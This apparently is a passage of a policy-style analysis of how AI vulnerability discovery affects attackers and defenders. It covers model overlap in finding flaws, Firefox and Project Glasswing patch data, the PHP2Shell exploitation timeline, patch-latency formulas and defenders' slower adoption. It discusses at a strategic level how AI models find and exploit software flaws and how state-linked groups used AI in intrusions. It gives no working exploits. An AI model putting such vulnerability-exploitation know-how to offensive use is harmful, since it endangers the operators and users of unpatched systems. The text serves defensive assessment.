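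### How often AI models find the same flaws

Discoveries by AI models are strongly correlated. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 148 of the 265 flaws and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, found 202. The newer model found all but four of the flaws that the older one found, plus 58 others.

If the attacker has the older model and the defender has the newer one, the attacker is left with four zero-days, compared with about 35 if their discoveries were uncorrelated. If they swap models, the attacker is left with 58, compared with 89 if discoveries were uncorrelated. Correlation helps the defender in both cases, but the attacker keeps about fourteen times as many zero-days when he has the newer model. This is close to Lohn's nested case, and it gives defenders a strong reason to want new models first.

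Models from different companies overlap less in the flaws they find. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each found about three quarters of the flaws, and together they found 238, or 31 more than Grok alone. The other five models added only four, so a defender who had used all three would have left very few flaws for an attacker using any of the eight to find.

All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If each model had found flaws independently of the others, fewer than one flaw would be expected to escape all eight. The flaws may be unusually hard to find, or the models may share a blind spot because they learned from similar data. Yang and colleagues also could not rule out that their grading was too strict. If the blind spot is real, attackers who depend on AI are fairly unlikely to find these flaws, but a skilled person still could.

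Models are more likely to find the same flaws when they review a single change, because they all look in the same place. When they search a whole program, what they find depends much more on chance. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had models search for bugs of all kinds in 20 open-source projects, and ran two of the models repeatedly. On average, 57% of what GPT-5.6 Luna reported in one run also appeared in another. For Muse Spark 1.3, the figure was 63%. An attacker and a defender who each ran the same model once would therefore get substantially different lists.

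The defender can reduce this gap by running the model more often. GPT-5.6 Luna had reported 5,689 distinct bugs after five runs and 7,472 after ten. Each of the last five runs added about 360 new reports on average, roughly 14% of what a single run produces. So an attacker who ran the model once would still find some bugs that a defender had not found after five to nine runs.

Some of those reports would be false. Paina and colleagues found that a statistical model with no upper limit on distinct reports best fitted the repeated runs. Since a program contains a finite number of bugs, they conclude that a growing share of the reports must be false if the runs continue indefinitely. The tests also covered ordinary bugs, most of which an attacker could not use, and the programs were written in languages that prevent the memory errors common in browsers.

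The bugs that different models found overlapped far more with each other than with the bugs that people fixed. The maintainers of the 20 projects fixed 2,457 bugs over 18 months, and the best AI configuration found only 20.8% of them. Yet a panel of AI models judged about 85% of a sample of the bug reports to be valid. Models tended to find local errors such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed failures to handle a supported kind of input. Even for bugs of the same type, the findings from two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes.

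If security flaws follow the same pattern, scanning with AI protects defenders better against attackers who use AI than against those who search by hand. The Firefox team's experience only partly fits this. According to SC Media's *Firefox report offers early insight into Claude Mythos AI model*, an elite human researcher could have found every AI-discovered bug the team had seen. That doesn't mean a human attacker would have found the same bugs.

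Models also differ in which known flaws they can exploit. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of this skill, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 targets. Mythos Preview alone succeeded on another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone on 26. If a defender postponed fixing every flaw that its own model couldn't exploit, an attacker with a different model could exploit some of them. Firefox's developers avoid this risk because they generally don't build exploits to judge how serious a flaw is. They assume that an attacker could, with enough effort, exploit any serious memory error, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

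### Whether a program can run out of flaws

Firefox is a good test of whether defenders can reach saturation, because it is a mature program and its developers have scanned it intensively with AI. Through 2025 they fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month. They fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, when the fixes for bugs found with Mythos Preview shipped. Older methods had missed some of these bugs for 15 or 20 years, and at least one was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively.

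In May, Mozilla wrote that there were still more flaws to find. Outsiders had reported 41 of the bugs fixed in April, and such reports had increased markedly in the preceding months. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a different company's model had found more flaws in Firefox. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, said that security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. It also said that Google had fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome in June.

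Firefox had not run out of flaws seven months after the first Mythos Preview scan, though defenders may still have made progress. Nobody has published how many of the 81 flaws were in old code that Mythos Preview had searched and how many arrived with newer releases. If most were old, the earlier scans were far from complete, but if most were new, the old flaws may be running out while developers add others. The 81 flaws took several months to find, whereas Firefox 150 alone fixed 271, but the two searches may have differed in effort, so the smaller number is weak evidence of decline.

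Public counts are becoming harder to compare too. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that when Firefox's own team found memory errors, it used to group many of them under a single CVE, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Firefox now publishes a separate advisory for each error, so the number of advisories can rise sharply even if the number of flaws doesn't change. They add that software makers don't have to request CVEs for flaws they find themselves, so counts from different companies may not be comparable either.

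A better test would be to repeat the same search on the same version of the code and see whether it still finds new flaws. Even then, finding none could be misleading. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. A large overlap suggests that few remain uncaught. GPT-6 Sol found 202 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, with 144 in common, so the standard formula gives a total of 202 × 148 / 144, or about 208. The true number was at least 265. The method assumes independent samples, but two similar models find many of the same flaws, which makes the software look more thoroughly searched than it is.

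How the defender organizes the search also matters. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a program from Anthropic that directs a more extensive security review, the model found six of the 23 flaws that all eight models had missed, at about ten times the usual cost. In Paina and colleagues' tests, models that searched an entire project in one session found less than 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Dividing the project into small groups of files raised that share roughly tenfold. A defender or attacker whose scans have stopped producing results may only need a better search procedure.

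But more searching brings diminishing returns. When Paina and colleagues increased GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort, the cost rose from $8 to $131, while the share of maintainers' bugs it found rose only from 5.3% to 17.3%. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that their pattern holds despite diminishing returns. However, such returns make saturation more expensive, because the last few flaws are likely to cost the most to find.

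Defenders can remove some flaws without finding them. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which the browser's privileged code builds its objects. Mozilla froze the prototypes so nobody could alter them, instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI scans, they found many failed attempts by the models to escape this way.

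## The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere

Freezing the prototypes protected Firefox users only once they had installed the new version. In the model of the search for flaws, defenders fix a flaw everywhere as soon as they find it, but in practice this often takes weeks or months. This delay, called patch latency, is the time from the discovery of a vulnerability to the installation of its fix on the affected systems.

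### From discovery to installation

Repairing a flaw in widely used software takes six steps. Someone verifies that the flaw is real and reports it to the software's maintainers, who write a patch and release it. The organizations that run the software then test the new version, to make sure it doesn't break anything they depend on, and install it.

AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview in a limited release called Project Glasswing. The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that verifying, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

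Verification is slow because people at outside security firms have to reproduce the model's findings and judge how serious they are. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. The firms had reviewed about a sixth of them and confirmed 94% of those. AI could take over more of this work, but its judgment of severity seems poor so far. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

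Reporting a flaw takes less work, but maintainers can handle only a limited number of reports. Many were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they could catch up.

AI helps more with writing the patch. Users of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who hear about the flaw from someone else.

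A release may then have to pass through several organizations before it reaches users. PHP is a programming language that runs on most websites' servers, and many of those servers get it through a Linux distribution. AWS's *CVE-2026-17543* (2026) lists a PHP flaw that became public on July 30. Amazon released corrected packages for its own version of Linux on August 4, so customers who relied on those packages had to wait five days for the fix.

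AI can help an organization list its software and write tests for an update, but someone still has to accept the risk of an outage and restart the system. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found that defenders had begun to automate threat detection with AI but had not widely used it to sort or fix vulnerabilities. The researchers expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term.

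The slowest step limits how much defenders gain from speeding up the others. Suppose it takes 10 days to verify and report a flaw, 14 to write and release the patch, and 30 to test and install it. If AI makes the first two steps ten times faster, the total falls from 54 days to about 32, so the whole process is only about 1.7 times faster.

### How many of Project Glasswing's flaws maintainers have fixed

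The share of flaws that maintainers have fixed depends heavily on which flaws are counted. Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the dashboard uses "disclosed" for flaws Anthropic has reported to maintainers, whether or not it has made them public. The table uses those reports as the denominator.

| Flaws reported by | Reported | Patched | Share patched |
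|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| May 22, 2026, high or critical only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| November 2, 2026, all severities | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

By May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws and only about 2% of the rest, so they were apparently fixing the worst ones first. The overall figure of 6% therefore makes their response look weaker than it was.

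Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, arrived at a much lower figure about five months into the project. He counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of 26,153 findings. But most of those findings were unverified and had never reached a maintainer, so the percentage is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers work. The 202 fixes are about 9% of the findings that the ledger showed as reported. Garrity also noticed that the dashboard gave 421 patched flaws at the time, which he could not reconcile with the ledger. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that the low patch count looked odd and that Anthropic had released too little detail to explain it.

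Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count in May. Software companies conventionally allow 90 days between reporting a flaw and making it public, and most of the reports were recent. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded.

A snapshot of a growing program understates the share of flaws that will eventually be fixed, because maintainers haven't had time to fix the newest ones. If Anthropic reported 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fixed each one after exactly three months, the dashboard would show 25% fixed after four months, even though maintainers would eventually fix them all. Average repair times have the opposite bias and make patching look faster than it is. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average includes only flaws that have already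 been patched, and early in a program those are mostly the quick ones.

By November, the 1,596 reports made by May 22 were more than five months old, so recent reports could no longer explain most of the gap. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic may be missing some patches and some early reports may have been duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November when the company stopped counting duplicates. Still, a large share of the flaws apparently had no fix well after the usual 90 days.

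These figures cover only the first part of the delay. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean many users have installed it.

### What a patch tells attackers

A patch protects the systems that install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong with the lines that changed. This is much easier than searching a whole program for an unknown flaw. Writing an exploit for the flaw used to be hard work, but Mythos Preview can now do it in hours.

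The release of a patch divides the delay in two. Before the release, only people who have found the flaw or heard about it can exploit it. Afterward, anyone who can read the patch could exploit the flaw. Verifying flaws and writing patches faster shortens the first period, but only installing patches faster shortens the second. If the owner of a system never installs the patch, publishing it makes that system less safe.

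Secrecy before a patch is released may also be getting less effective. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who knew roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about. That was enough for his AI agents to find it, and he could have exploited it well before the patch was public. In open-source projects, several people often discuss a fix before it is released, and a vague remark that would once have been harmless could now reveal the flaw.

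### The share of systems still exposed

A simple formula shows how patching speed and exploit speed interact. Suppose that after the release of a patch, half of the remaining unpatched systems install it every *h* days, and that an exploit appears on day *t*. The share of systems still exposed on that day is

exposed share = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days. If *h* is 30 and attackers take 30 days to write an exploit, 50% of systems are still unpatched when it is ready. If AI helps attackers write it in three days, 93% are still unpatched. Halving *h* to 15 days lowers this only to 87%. Defenders have to patch ten times faster, matching the attackers' speedup, to get back to 50%.

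Some systems never get a patch. They may run legacy software, which its makers no longer support, or sit inside a machine that nobody can easily update. If a share *L* of systems is in this position, the formula becomes

exposed share = L + (1 − L) × 2^(−t/h)

The last column of the table assumes that this share is 10%.

| Days to patch half of the remaining systems (*h*) | Day the exploit appears (*t*) | Exposed if all eventually patch | Exposed if 10% never patch |
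|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 55% |
| 30 | 3 | 93% | 94% |
| 15 | 3 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

Legacy systems hardly affect the result while all defenders are slow to fix flaws, but they matter most once other defenders become fast, because they are then nearly the only targets left.

The exposed share depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so it does not change if AI shortens both by the same factor. An assessor can therefore use patch latency as an argument against crediting both sides equally only if AI shortens the time to an exploit by a larger factor than it shortens installation.

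The exposed share also doesn't measure how long the exposure lasts. When *h* is 30, a system that is still unpatched when the exploit appears stays unpatched for another 43 days on average, if its owner ever patches it. When *h* is 3, the average is about four days. If both sides become ten times faster, half of the systems are still unpatched when the exploit appears, but attackers have a tenth of the time to reach them. That helps defenders unless attackers also work through their list of targets ten times faster.

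### Measured speeds

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a baseline from before AI models could reliably write exploits. It looked at vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been exploited. Organizations took about 55 days to fix half of them after patches became available, while the median time until mass exploitation appeared on the internet was five days. With those values, the formula gives an exposed share of 94%. About 8% of the vulnerabilities were still open after a year, compared with the 1% that the formula predicts without legacy systems, so real patching has a long tail.

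Attackers were getting faster before AI could help much. The security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to exploitation fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. A reader's comment on Schneier's post cites Mandiant's later *M-Trends* report for an average of minus seven days, meaning exploitation typically began a week before the patch. CJ Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, reports that groups linked to China tried to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

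Averages like Mandiant's cover only flaws that someone exploited. Attackers ignore most vulnerabilities, and patching those slowly does no harm. A negative average also combines attacks that began before the patch with attacks that began after it. Zero-days exploited long before the patch lower the average, but faster installation would not have stopped those attacks before the patch came out.

There is less evidence that companies have sped up patch installation to match. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, Alspach (October 2026) wrote that many companies can still take weeks or months to patch, and that progress since April had been very uneven. Some vendors now find and fix flaws faster. Anthropic reported in May that Oracle was doing so several times faster than before, and that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls,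 contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Customers then have more patches to test and install.

Patches for different supported versions of a product may also arrive at different times. In an earlier attack on Cisco software that controls access to company networks, AWS found attackers using a flaw before Cisco had released complete patches for every affected version. Some customers had no patch to install, so patching promptly could not have protected them.

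### Two PHP flaws in October 2026

In August 2026, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, affected every version released in the last decade. The PHP Foundation planned to publish patches on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) describes what happened instead.

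On October 20, someone leaked information about the flaws on the Hacker News forum. Public bodies in France, the Dutch national cybersecurity center and the University of Vienna took websites offline while they waited for the fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a request resembling an exploit reached one of the company's decoy servers about sixteen hours before the patches came out. Amazon's decoys recorded several different exploits the next morning, hours before the release.

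Moses reports that Amazon later found in its records an attempt from October 17, before the leak, that came from an anonymized address. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaws. The information may have leaked earlier, or the attacker may have found them independently. It is unclear whether the early attempts would have worked against real servers, since decoys can record attempts even when they aren't exploitable.

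Exploit attempts multiplied once the patches were public. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the following day. Attackers could work from the patch and also from working exploits that security researchers published.

Meanwhile, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected package and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Those using PHP 8.1 or older got no official patch, and many servers run outdated versions, as *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes. OffSeq lists corrected source code for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but a server's owner has to know about it and install it separately.

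In the formula, *t* was zero or less, and every affected server was exposed when the first exploits appeared. Faster installation could still have shortened the exposure afterward. AI helped both sides. OpenAI's project helped find the flaws, and a suspected Chinese group later used an AI-assisted version of the attack to take full control of 25 servers and enter a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

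The millions of attempts did not produce millions of victims, a distinction SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* makes in its headline. The exposed share is the most that attackers could reach, and the damage may be far smaller.

### A queue of unpatched flaws

The formula covers one flaw at a time, but defenders face a steady supply of them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone discovers or creates it, and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Defenders can patch only a limited number at a time, while attackers succeed more often when the queue is longer because they have more flaws to choose from.

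In their main example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5. The paper compares three cases:

| Case | New flaws per unit of time | Patching capacity | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI makes both sides four times faster | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI helps attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

When both attackers and defenders use AI, there are more successful exploits than when neither does, but fewer than when only attackers do. If both sides become four times faster, the queue stays the same length and each flaw is as likely to be exploited as before. But four times as many flaws pass through the queue, so successful exploits also quadruple. Yun and colleagues conclude that defenders who only match the attackers' acceleration may not reduce the number of exploits.

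The exact figures are doubtful. In the long run, patches and exploits should add up to the number of new flaws, but 2.5 and 2.06 add up to 4.56, not 5. Solving the model directly from the stated settings gives 2.5, 10 and 17.5 exploits for the three cases. The ranking is the same, and exploits still quadruple when both sides use AI.

That result assumes that AI also quadruples the number of new flaws. If AI makes patching and exploitation four times faster but flaws keep arriving at the old rate, defenders can patch twice as many as arrive. The queue nearly empties, and exploits fall from 2.5 to about 0.1. With these settings, equal uplift produces more exploits only if AI increases the number of new flaws by more than about two and a half times.

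The supply may well have grown by more than that, judging by the jump in Firefox's security fixes in April. But many of those fixes were for old bugs that defenders had found privately, and attackers could not exploit these until they found the bugs themselves or saw the patch. In the model, attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as it joins the queue, so the model overstates the danger of private discoveries. It also assumes that flaws arrive at a constant rate, whereas a first AI scan of old code may produce a surge that later subsides.

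Yun and colleagues tested a more detailed version of the model on over 4,400 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. The model closely reproduced changes in the queue's length. Repair times had a heavy tail, meaning very long delays were much more common than they would be if flaws left the queue at a steady rate. A surge of discoveries could therefore lengthen the queue long after the surge had ended.

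In a simulation using the same recorded flaws, the researchers let a learning algorithm decide when to spend more or less on patching. With the same total budget, it reduced the average number of unpatched flaws by more than 90% compared with existing practice. Real maintainers, especially volunteers, can't shift their working hours so freely, but the result suggests that much of the delay comes from too little capacity during surges.

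### Ways to shorten the delay or get around it

Automatic updates remove the need for each owner to act. Suppose 70% of systems update themselves within a day and the rest patch at the old rate, with *h* at 30 days. An exploit on day 3 can then affect 28% of systems instead of 93%, a far bigger improvement than halving *h* for everyone. But a harmful update spreads just as fast. Moses describes a North Korean group that compromised widely used open-source libraries. An organization that automatically installs every new version of such a library may install the attacker's code.

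Centrally run services can be fixed faster still. When a company provides email or a database over the internet, its engineers can fix a flaw once for all customers, often before telling anyone. Attackers who never see the server's code have no patch to study. For these services, *h* might be measured in hours. But much of an organization's software may still run on its own machines, and a flaw that the provider fails to fix exposes all its customers at once.

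Temporary mitigations give defenders more time by making *t* later. An administrator can switch off a vulnerable feature, block suspicious requests with a firewall or, as in the PHP case, take a website offline. If a firewall rule blocks an exploit from day 3 until day 30, 50% of systems are still unpatched when the exploit starts working, instead of 93%. However, attackers may find a way around the rule, and taking a website offline stops people from using it. Giving defenders early access to a new model also gives them more time. Anthropic recommends measures such as secure default settings and multi-factor authentication partly because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

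Defenders can also patch more selectively. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture estimated to Alspach that about 80% of clients' early conversations about Mythos concerned patching faster, but that by October about 80% concerned rethinking their whole approach, including looking for the flaws that attackers could reach. Defenders can then patch a machine that is open to the internet before one protected by a firewall rule. But Alspach reports a warning that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so an organization that fixes only the highest-rated flaws may still be vulnerable.

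Lohn argues more generally that defenders have more to gain from speed because they are so slow now. The formula supports him. When *h* is 30 and exploits already appear on day 3, making attackers another ten times faster raises the exposed share only from 93% to 99%, while making defenders ten times faster lowers it to 50%. An equal gain in speed therefore helps defenders more once attackers are this far ahead, and an assessor could reasonably set *w* above 1 for that gain.

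Faster patch writing helps defenders only to the extent that patches are installed sooner, and a model that writes patches ten times faster may not speed up installation by as much. A bank with automatic updates might get nearly the full benefit. An organization with nobody to install patches gains little from having them sooner, and there was no official patch for a server running PHP 7.

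## Why defenders may adopt AI tools more slowly

A bank that can afford every AI security tool on the market may still wait months before using one, and longer before letting it change anything on the network. If attackers start using the same model in its first week, only they benefit from it until the bank adopts it. Guo and colleagues give this delay as one of their main reasons for expecting attackers to gain more in the short term.

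### What a mistake costs each side

They argue that defenders may adopt AI tools more slowly partly because a tool's failure can do them more harm than it does attackers. An attacker whose AI-written exploit doesn't work can adjust it and run it again, or try it on someone else's server. If a defender's tool misses an attack, it may let an intruder in, and if it blocks something harmless, it interrupts the business. A bad automatic patch can also stop a business, so someone has to check machine-written patches before installing them, which uses up part of the time that AI saved.

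Guo and colleagues add that attackers mostly want scale from a tool, while defenders mostly want reliability, which includes knowing when the tool is likely to be wrong. Someone who attacks a million devices at once can do well even if the attack fails on nearly all of them. AI is already good at replacing human labor, which suits attackers, but it is less dependable. A company using AI to detect malware often can't tell why the AI flagged a particular program, and so can't predict the next false alarm.

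False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's network produces a million harmless events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten that are part of real attacks. A detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless events, producing 10,000 false alarms a day. The table shows what happens as the detector improves, assuming an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm.

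| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 833 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 83 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 8 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 50 minutes |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would need more than 100 analysts just to dismiss false alarms. It could instead let the detector block whatever it flags, but this would block 10,000 harmless events to stop ten attacks. Automatic blocking is worthwhile only if stopping an attack saves more than 1,000 times what a wrong block costs. This may be true of suspicious emails, which an employee can retrieve from quarantine, but probably not of customers' payments.

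A scammer can use an AI tool that fails most of the time. If AI-written messages fool 1% of a million recipients, the scammer has 10,000 victims, and the 990,000 failed messages cost very little.

Equal improvements can therefore have unequal effects. If the scammer's messages become twice as convincing, the number of victims doubles. But if a detector's false-alarm rate falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, it still produces far more alarms than most security teams can check. Another tenfold improvement reduces the alarms to about what one analyst can check in a day, so the company can use the detector. Measuring the defensive benefit in proportion to accuracy would overstate the effect of the first improvement and understate that of the second.

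Guo and colleagues suggest that defenders also use AI to filter out the most obviously harmless alarms so that people can concentrate on the rest. If a second tool correctly dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms, only 100 would reach an analyst. But the second tool might make the same mistakes as the first, and it might also dismiss a real attack.

### Keeping systems running

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers, grounding airlines and disrupting businesses in many other sectors. Lohn uses the outage, which involved no attacker or AI system, to show why defenders are cautious about changing systems that people depend on. Users may tolerate a restart only once a day, and contracts may limit how long a service can be down. Faster tools don't help much if the defender has to wait for the next permitted restart.

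*Cybersecurity AI* measured how much this requirement matters. In 23 matches, two AI teams each received an identical vulnerable machine, and had fifteen minutes to protect their own while attacking the other's. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The results for the 46 teams depend heavily on what counts as a successful defense:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
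| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest standard, which ignores whether services stay up, defense succeeded almost twice as often as attack. More than half of those defensive successes disappear when services have to stay up, and the remaining differences between attack and defense are not statistically significant. Some interruptions happened because agents broke other settings, such as those for remote login, rather than because of the patch itself. Counting patches alone would therefore have included many changes that a real company would have had to reverse. The defenders also had an advantage, because they started with full control of their own machines while the attackers had only an address.

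AI could make changes safer as well as faster. Lohn expects that tools for testing updates could give defenders more confidence in installing them, and that "live patching", which changes software without restarting it, could let them act more quickly. He is less hopeful that AI will make the updates themselves more reliable, because large companies with teams of experts already write many of them. A substantial improvement might require superhuman AI.

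For now, defenders also have no standard way to check whether an AI tool is reliable enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that this makes adoption difficult in critical sectors, while attackers face no such constraint. A hospital or power company that wants evidence of reliability may have to run its own trials.

### Permission to buy and permission to act

Defenders need a purchase approved before they can try a tool. Lohn notes that procurement rules can impose long delays on AI and security tools, and that it is hard to find officials who understand the technology well enough to evaluate it quickly. The defenders of a classified network need formal approval to load an AI tool onto it, while an intruder who has broken in does not.

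These delays matter more when models improve quickly. If approval takes nine months and a better model comes out every three, the company's new tool is three releases behind when it arrives. That can hurt the company when attackers have the latest model, as the comparison of two OpenAI models in the code-review test showed. Lohn suggests approving a whole product line in advance, so that each new release is available immediately.

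Even after a company has bought a tool, its security staff may lack the authority to let it act. They may need approval from users or managers to stop a program, erase a compromised laptop or change a spam filter's threshold. Lohn thinks organizations could delegate more of these decisions, at some technical and legal risk. He also thinks fear of an adversary's AI could push them to delegate sooner than improvements in their own tools would.

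### How many defenders use AI

Most large organizations already use some AI for security, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In its survey, 77% of respondents said their organization had implemented any AI-enabled tools for cybersecurity. The survey ran from late August to October 1, 2025, and the results cover 804 respondents in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives.

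This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that defenders are slow, but a company can truthfully answer yes to the question just because its email filter uses machine learning, which security products relied on long before language models. Detecting phishing and other email threats was the most common use, at 52%, followed by detecting and responding to intrusions at 46% and automating security operations at 43%. Respondents could choose no more than three uses, so some of these figures may be too low. The respondents are senior leaders rather than a random sample, and larger organizations report more adoption than small ones.

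The question also counts a tool as adopted regardless of what it may do without a person's approval. A tool that only advises analysts leaves the decision to them, and a mistake wastes some of their time. The same tool with authority to disconnect a server can stop an intruder at three in the morning, but it can also shut down a hospital's records system by mistake.

Answers to another question suggest that many organizations let AI recommend actions but not take them without human approval. When the World Economic Forum asked what made it difficult to adopt AI for security, 41% of respondents chose "AI-generated security responses must be validated by a human before implementing". Others may require the same check without considering it an obstacle. The most common answer was insufficient knowledge or skills, at 54%, and 39% cited uncertainty about risk. About a third cited a lack of funds,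 so money is not the main reason for delay among these respondents.

The share of organizations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in 2026. These checks should prevent some failures, but each one delays deployment.

A later announcement, the World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026), says companies are moving from pilot projects to real deployment. It repeats the 77% figure, which IDM's *WEF Report Maps AI's Role in Cybersecurity* traces to the previous year's survey, so the figure is not evidence of further growth. The case studies are more informative about how companies use the tools. Accenture cut the time to analyze a website's security from 15 minutes to under one, and IBM shortened its investigations by 37%. Both mainly concern analysis, where people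 can check the result before anyone acts on it.

### How far attackers have adopted AI

Evidence from criminal forums suggests that attackers have not adopted AI tools as readily as the asymmetry argument implies. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of these forums for discussions that mentioned AI. Their main sample contains 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, of which they analyzed 3,203 closely. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled criminals used chatbots much as ordinary programmers do, to check errors and look up code. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already download working scripts.

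AI had more effect on activities that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and carrying out some romance scams. This fits the distinction between scale and reliability, because a bot farm can work even if many of its messages are bad. But criminals who prefer a tested script to an AI-written one evidently care about reliability too.

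Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a similar pattern on Dread, a dark web discussion forum. They searched about 373,000 posts and comments in nine fraud-related communities for 32 AI-related terms, and only 0.30% contained one. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches, while the community about exploiting banks had only three and the one about money laundering had five. Mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month afterward.

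The 0.30% and 77% figures don't show that defenders are far ahead, because the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of organizations. Counting messages may miss criminals who use AI every day without mentioning it, and include people who discuss it but never use it. Hughes and colleagues also deliberately left out organized crime groups and states, which may be the attackers that matter most to a large company.

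The evidence that states use AI is stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes state-linked groups using it to analyze published vulnerabilities, write hacking tools and avoid detection. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. At the time of the safety report's publication in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out entirely by itself. Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, but that other causes probably mattered more in the growth of data theft.

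The survey dates from 2025, Hughes and colleagues' main sample ends in December 2025, and the Dread posts end in January 2026. All of this evidence predates Mythos Preview, so it cannot show which side has adopted 2026 models faster. The forum studies do suggest that most criminals will not reorganize their work around a cheap, capable tool just because it has been available for two or three years.

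### Attackers can have reasons to wait too

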